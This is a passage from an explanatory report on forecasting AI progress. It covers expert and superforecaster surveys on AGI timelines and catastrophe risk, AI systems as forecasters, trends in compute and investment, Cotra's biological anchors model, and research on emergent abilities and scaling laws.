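LEAP's eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included that question. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system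 exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is therefore a conditional forecast. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Without the condition, the 50% date is in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.)

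LEAP's experts are more cautious than the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. This is even though LEAP's milestone is easier, since it leaves out physical work, and its experts answered after more than two more years of fast progress. The panel's mix of economists, policy specialists and AI researchers could explain some of the difference, but LEAP's expert groups have mostly agreed with one another, so the different wording may matter more.

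The same round had two questions about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the horizon reach eight hours? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| What will the longest horizon be by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and passed three hours before it closed. Superforecasters now expected slightly faster progress than the experts did on both the time horizon and AGI. In 2022, superforecasters had given AGI only about a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050, though the question then was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

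LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can distinguish changes in panelists' views from changes in who is on the panel. In 2025 and again in 2026, it asked panelists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among panelists who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Despite nine months of rapid progress, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

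The ninth round, in May and June 2026, covered harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates assuming slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The estimate in the middle row below, made without either assumption, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

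| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says the chances differ roughly fivefold between slow and rapid progress. By 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold, though both chances are small.

Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by a factor of five. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) uses an election to explain why. The economy may be more likely to do badly if the opposition wins, perhaps only because a weak economy helped the opposition win. Similarly, AI might progress rapidly because governments failed to regulate it, and that failure could itself add to the danger.

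LEAP's experts put the probability at 5% by 2100, less than half the 12% that the tournament's AI specialists gave in 2022 for almost the same event. As with the survey of safety leaders, the estimate depends heavily on who is asked. The tournament's organisers contacted organisations that work on existential risk, while LEAP's sought prominent people in AI, economics and policy.

The superforecasters were more worried than the experts about disasters smaller than extinction. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The superforecasters' low figures for extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is safe.

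The tenth round, in June and July, was about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely change in either case.

### The reasons panelists give

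In LEAP's first three rounds, participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts. More than 600,000 came from experts and superforecasters, and the rest came from the public. Murphy and colleagues used these explanations to look for the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that some experts expect an explosion of abilities once AI improves the development of AI. The organisers designed the fourth round to collect forecasts about that mechanism.

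The written reasons from the ninth and tenth rounds are mostly about what AI would do to the world, and how quickly:

| Subject | Reasons for larger or earlier effects | Reasons for smaller or later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt | Smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first |
| Government limits on releasing a model | Anthropic held back its Mythos model, so dangerous abilities have arrived | Companies' own restraint takes the place of state action, and governments usually regulate use rather than release |
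| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | AI could reduce poverty where these diseases are common | Poverty and weak health systems would remain even with new treatments |
| Economic growth in poorer countries | Much higher growth is possible if AI advances rapidly | Robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries |

Both optimists and pessimists accepted that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as many as a tenth of humanity. Most of the reasons for expecting smaller effects are about institutions and poverty rather than the limits of the technology, partly because many of the questions were about what would follow from a given rate of AI progress.

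The institute's summaries use words such as "many", "some" and "several", rather than counts, to describe how common these views were. They are a good guide to the arguments but give only a rough idea of how many panelists hold each one.

### AI systems as forecasters

Panels are slow and expensive, and AI systems can now do some of the same work. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability.

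ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are about data series such as share prices, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often require more judgement about one-off events. In July Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on this second kind.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters were "statistically indistinguishable", which means the data are consistent with equal skill but also with a small advantage for either side. If the two were equally accurate overall, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

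A bigger problem with the comparison is that the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often, and both habits improve accuracy. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

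Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A system that copies the market price can score well without adding anything to what traders already know, and it would have nothing to copy on a question without a market.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on old human answers by running contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions and 173 bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

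Specialised systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with one of the companies that build them, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Simpler bots did worse than their rankings suggest. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished behind only 32 of 1,130 people in the spring Cup. But many of the 1,130 answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was 33rd, below the middle.

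### AI estimates of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a website on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of various disasters. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and gives its probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of their estimates.

At launch they gave a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030. They gave 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, while LEAP experts gave 2% and 5% for those dates.

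Those figures imply that the hazard rate in the models' forecasts peaks in the middle of the period, at about 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, and is half that over the following fifty years. The size of the risk differs between models, however. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

AI models that answer without searching the web also agree with one another far more than human researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gave 241 models AI Impacts' survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers who had answered the same question.

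Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be 241 independent judgements. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include published surveys on this question. In 18% of their explanations they referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk also concludes that AI may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, typically 7% for the cheapest models and about 13% for the most expensive. More capable models may estimate the risk more accurately, but their answers may also reflect more of what worried people have written. AIRO's models could also be repeating published forecasts, since they can find LEAP's figures on the web.

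The institute's case for trusting AIRO rests largely on the models' accuracy on ForecastBench, but that accuracy is weak evidence that they can estimate probabilities as small as 0.47%. Suppose a system answers 0.5% to 200 unrelated questions, and none of the events happens. The chance of this result is 37% if the true probability of each event is 0.5%, and 82% if it is 0.1%. The result is therefore consistent with both probabilities, although one is five times the other. There is also no set of past cases similar to a catastrophe by 2050 from which to draw such questions.

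AIRO's models also estimate how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model's estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was higher if the best AI system in March 2027 scored at the upper quartile of that model's forecast on an index of AI capabilities. The group's estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. But about a year before Alexander wrote, the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

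Good forecasters may also be weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, both people and AI systems with excellent forecasting records gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, a few months before it did. One miss at 5% proves little, but Alexander considers it part of a pattern in which good forecasters underestimate AI every year. Some experts he consulted doubt that AI differs from other subjects in this respect.

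The institute is having AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether the systems can tell what causes what. Researchers can measure a decision's effect by reloading a saved game, changing that decision and playing on from there many times.

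## Investment and hardware trends as a basis for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run, even when a developer publishes little else. It has also grown unusually steadily. The research institute Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

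The training compute of the leading language models has grown slightly faster. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as many.

### From dollars to effective compute

Forecasters break the trend into parts that they can project separately:

training compute = spending × computation per dollar

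effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

Spending here is the cost of one training run. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods and data have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a new method achieves the same result with a third of the compute, effective compute triples without any new chips.

Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates do too. The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and its supporting data. The last row is a personal best guess by Epoch AI researcher Ho (2026) in *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

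| Quantity | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 4× to 6× (90% interval) |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | – |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36× to 1.66× (90% interval) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× | 2× to 50× (80% interval) |

The figures for training are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Most of the growth comes from higher spending, and only a small part from better chips.

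Chips also improve less smoothly than the yearly average suggests. Epoch AI found that computation per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Extrapolating from the earlier rate would have badly underestimated growth over the next eighteen months.

Algorithmic gains are much harder to measure. Researchers often compare models with similar scores to see how much less training compute the later ones needed. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so there are few models to compare, and one odd pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that monthly gain over a year would give a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold.

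Several estimates put gains in algorithmic efficiency at close to threefold a year. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated 3×, although its 95% interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5× to 64×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about 3×, based on the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

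*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used METR's time horizon to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5×. It estimated how much the horizon grows with compute alone and attributed the remaining growth to algorithms. However, it based the estimate for compute on only two model families.

Ho's guess is higher partly because it includes the later stages of training, which the published studies mostly miss. He says his numbers are rough and might change from one day to the next.

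### Four years ahead

The example below uses the lower figure of 3× for algorithms. In the right-hand column, spending grows by 125% a year instead of 250%, so it multiplies by 2.25 rather than 3.5.

| Growth over four years | All trends continue | Spending growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5⁴ = 150× | 2.25⁴ = 26× |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49⁴ = 4.9× | 4.9× |
| Training compute | 740× | 126× |
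| Algorithmic gain | 3⁴ = 81× | 81× |
| Effective compute | about 60,000× | about 10,000× |

Halving the growth in spending leaves effective compute about six times lower. Because effective compute still grows so fast, the slower path reaches 60,000× only about nine months later. If spending stopped growing altogether, the delay would be more than three years.

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters far more. Lowering its assumed rate from 3× to 2× a year reduces projected effective compute almost as much as halving the growth in spending. If the rate stayed within Ho's range for four years, effective compute could grow anywhere from about 12,000-fold to more than four billion-fold.

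The table also assumes that algorithms would improve just as fast with less money, which may be false. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold.

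A method invented once can keep producing "algorithmic progress" for years, simply because developers apply it in larger training runs. If they spend less, some of that progress disappears too. For example, if slower spending cut the algorithmic rate from 3× to 2×, effective compute would grow only about 2,000-fold in four years.

This evidence is only suggestive. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that models had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better training data than by larger scale.

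### What scaling laws predict

Compute is useful for forecasting because of scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its performance. In 2022 a team at DeepMind fitted one of the best known:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here *L* is the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because text is never fully predictable. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*.

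DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take a hundred times the compute and reduce the loss to 1.81. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.81 to choosing among about six.

Scaling laws predict a model's average error over a huge amount of text. A small fall in that average could come from many different improvements, so nobody can tell from the prediction whether a larger model will be able to fix a software bug or plan an experiment.

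The formula also leaves out training that happens after a model has learned to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who had predicted training compute exactly would still have missed this change.

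### The biological anchors model

To predict when AGI will arrive from trends in compute, a forecaster has to assume how much compute AGI needs, and the traditional guide is the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's processing speed to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach, and each predicted the late 2020s.

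In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train, not just run, a system with abilities like the brain's. Her milestone was "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She did not know which comparison with biology was right, so she used six and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists the six in a summary of her report.

One of these "anchors" was all the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. Another was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. A third was based on the amount of information in the human genome. The remaining three assumed an artificial neural network with roughly the brain's processing power, and differed in how long after an action the network receives feedback on whether it worked.

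The amount of computation needed for training depends heavily on the "horizon", the time it takes to learn the result of an action. Someone playing a slot machine learns the result in a second, while someone starting a company may wait years. Alexander (2022) explains in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra's assumptions imply a network with about 10¹⁵ parameters, which needs roughly *H* × 10³⁰ operations to train, where *H* is the horizon in seconds. A horizon of one second gives 10³⁰ operations, and a horizon of one year gives about 3 × 10³⁷.

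Cotra then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when developers could afford each amount of training compute. In her report, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast of transformative AI used assumptions about spending and chip prices that turned out to be close. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) attributes the forecast's late date mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

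Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She used a lower rate because she expected slower progress on a harder and less clearly defined goal. Later research suggested that progress is faster on hard tasks, because easy ones have less room left for improvement.

The table gives a simplified calculation of how much this mattered. Alexander describes the model as spanning about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. The table assumes constant growth from 2020. Cotra did not make that assumption, so its years are not her forecasts.

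| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Time to grow by 10¹² | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model expected | 3.6× | 22 years | 2042 |
| Corrected for algorithms only | 8.3× | 13 years | 2033 |
| As it turned out | 10.7× | 12 years | 2032 |

The algorithmic estimate alone accounts for nearly nine of the ten years between the top and bottom rows. By comparison, lengthening the horizon from one second to one year would add seven years at the actual growth rate.

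When John Crox put updated growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Davidson's version also allows for AI speeding up its own development, so the change in algorithms only partly explains why 2030 is so much earlier than Cotra's date.

Alexander finds this somewhat encouraging, since a model with one bad input can be corrected. But Crox made the correction in 2025, when he already knew how fast the inputs had grown and many people already expected AGI around 2030. His result confirms that growth rates were the model's main weakness, but it does not test whether the brain is a good guide to how much compute AGI needs.

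The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected that comparison from the start and expected someone to discover a quite different method of building AI before the 2050s. No such method has replaced deep learning so far, but he was right to expect AI to arrive sooner than the model predicted.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the more practical criticism that Cotra had treated the rate of algorithmic progress as a single number rather than a range. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Including her own uncertainty about the rate would have widened the forecast even if the median had stayed the same.

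### How much money is going in

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. In August 2026, analysts expected the largest US cloud companies to spend $794 billion on it that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

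The $794 billion is not a measure of US investment in AI. Some of it goes on other things or is spent abroad, and it leaves out private companies and foreign ones. After adjusting for this, Goldman Sachs estimates AI investment in 2026 at $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States. It projects the US figure as a share of the economy:

| Year | AI investment as a share of US GDP |
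|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8% |
| 2027 | 2.5% |
| 2028 | 2.8% |

Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. investingLive (2025) names electrification and the dot-com boom as the bank's examples. By this measure, AI spending is large but not unprecedented, and it could nearly double as a share of the economy after 2028 and still be within the historical range. However, a handful of past booms is too little evidence to predict where AI investment will peak.

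The projection also implies a slowdown. If nominal GDP grows 5% a year, US investment would rise by about 46% in 2027 and 18% in 2028. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, the computing power bought each year would grow about 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold in 2028, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold for the current rate.

A longer projection by the same bank has a similar shape. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) projects that worldwide spending on AI chips, data centres and power will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, while annual growth falls from 32% to 4%. Lee and Greenbaum stress that the total is very sensitive to a few assumptions.

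Such projections have tended to be too low. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs noted in *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* that analysts had consistently underestimated AI spending, and the figure in its own title soon looked low. In October 2026, the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth at nine American and Chinese cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which would take their spending above $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

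Total investment cannot keep pace with the cost of leading training runs. If US investment grew 3.5-fold a year from 1.8% of GDP, it would reach about 22% in 2028 and 77% in 2029. Training runs can keep growing at their current rate for a while only by using a larger share of the available chips.

### What could slow the growth

Shortages of chips and finished data centres are the most immediate limits, because they are already holding companies back. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. In May, Epoch AI researchers estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Export controls make advanced chips even scarcer for Chinese developers.

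A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 are mostly planned or under construction already. This makes compute easier to forecast two years ahead than five. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, currently the largest, until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion site should have about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

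Data center construction depends on access to electricity. AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company with money and chips still has to find a site with enough power, and power plants and grid connections can take years to build.

Financing has tightened but does not yet seem to be the main obstacle. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026. The four big spenders' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier. They increasingly need to borrow, and lenders could pull back if fears of overvaluation and circular financing grow. In August, however, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate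 obstacle.

Data is the limit whose timing is hardest to predict. Under the scaling law above, developers do best by increasing parameters and data at similar rates. The 740-fold growth in training compute in the four-year example would therefore require about 27 times as much data, and people do not write that much more text in four years. Developers already make up part of the difference with text generated by other models and with purpose-built practice tasks, but nobody knows how much of it these substitutes can eventually cover.

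Developers have been making training runs longer, but a run that lasts more than about a year risks being overtaken by a later one with better chips and methods. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that growth in training compute would fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year if runs stopped getting longer.

The other limit on training compute is the supply of chips. Training compute for the leading models grows about 5-fold a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of the world's supply roughly doubles each year. If that share were 3% today, it would reach 100% in about five years. Growth would have to slow well before then, since companies also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

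Leading AI developers still have some room to increase their share of global AI compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI expects the present trends in training compute and cost to continue through 2030. Anyone who forecasts that they will continue much longer has to explain where the chips would come from.

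## Emergent capabilities and sudden jumps

A forecaster who knew exactly how much computing power developers would use could still be surprised by what the resulting models can do. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers scale up training, but its success at a particular task can stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise steeply.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. One of their examples was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3:

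| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

Someone who had tested only the smallest versions might have concluded that language models cannot add.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

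One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Even its developers misjudged what more scale would do. They suspected the model's design was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model, but Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, beat guessing after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly eight times as many as GPT-3.

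Techniques can be emergent too. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step improved its answers to maths problems only if the model had been trained with at least about 10²³ operations. A developer who tested the idea only on small models would have discarded it, yet today's reasoning models depend on it.

### How scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has *L* steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability *p*^*L*. For a task with ten steps:

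| Success on each step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's accuracy on each step rises by five points each time, but its score on the whole task rises by 9, then 15, then 25 points. A test that gave credit for each correct step would show a steady climb from 80% to 95%.

Small tests also miss early improvement. A model that gets each step of a ten-step question right half the time completes all ten steps in about one in a thousand attempts. On a test with 200 such questions, it has an 82% chance of scoring zero.

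Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether the scoring method explained the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability. When they counted how many digits were wrong, rather than whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They then made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them just as harshly.

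Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went too far when it presented the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The researchers found the smoother measures after the larger models existed, but a forecaster has to choose a measure beforehand and know what level of it makes the whole task work. People usually want the whole task done, and software that gets eight steps out of ten right may be worthless. A jump in an all-or-nothing score can therefore be a real jump in usefulness, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

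### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that several emergent tasks were multiple-choice, so errors compounding over many steps could not fully explain the jumps.

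*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a direct test on two sets of multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. The researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, a measure that can rise gradually. This probability still began to improve only once the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level.

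Another objection is that the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify emergence misses some jumps. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a task on which successive models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as emergent, though most people would call the last step a jump.

Random variation between training runs may explain some of the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same small models repeatedly, changing only the random starting values. Some runs learned a skill and others did not, with few in between, even when performance was scored on a continuous metric. The probability that a run would learn the skill rose gradually with scale.

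If 20% of runs learn a skill at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after, a developer that can afford only one run at each size will see the skill either appear suddenly or not appear at all. Even someone who understood the process perfectly could forecast only the probability that a run would learn the skill. But the evidence for this variation between runs comes from toy models and partly retrained language models, because nobody can afford to train dozens of the largest ones.

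The scale at which an ability appears is also not fixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a short first round of training on artificial data tended to make several abilities appear earlier. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. For forecasting, whether abilities emerge suddenly matters less than whether anyone can predict a model's scores before training it.

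### Predicting scores from smaller models

The simplest way to predict task performance is to rescale the scores and fit a straight line relating them to training loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that the line fit closely in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

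More elaborate methods do much better. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) groups tasks by difficulty, because easy and hard ones improve at different rates. It fits a curve to each group with a usable trend, then uses those groups to estimate the score on the full test. Its average error was 1.55% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the training histories of publicly available models to predict how scores tend to develop. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard curves. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the amount of text in the prompt as an input as well as training compute, since a model may do better when it sees more examples.

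Forecast errors can shrink only so far, because the scores themselves are noisy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) predicted how a model with 13 billion parameters would score on 30 tasks. The model's score varied between saved versions near the end of training, and the paper suggests that the size of this variation sets a lower limit on the error of any forecast.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, watched small models during training for an internal change known to come before a particular ability, then predicted a range of 300 training steps in which the ability would appear. It appeared within that range in all 15 runs he had set aside for testing. The method works only for abilities that someone has named in advance and whose precursors are known.

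An error of two percentage points would be remarkably small in most kinds of forecasting. But these methods predict scores on existing tests, mostly for models similar to those used to fit the method. Forecasts of AGI cover years in which developers may change how they train models, and they concern work that may not have a test yet.

### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and a typical test has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As models steadily improve, their scores rise slowly at first, then quickly through the middle, and slowly again near the top.

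Forecasters can straighten this curve by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. On a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), each doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress.

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.81 |
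| 10% to 12% | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.20 |

Going from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, and three and a half times as much as going from 10% to 12%. Todd says his forecasts underestimated the pace of progress partly because he didn't appreciate this.

Suppose the best score on a new test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. The table compares two ways to extend the trend:

| Years since the first score | Same gain in points each year | Same gain in log-odds each year |
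|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 7 | 16% | 75% |

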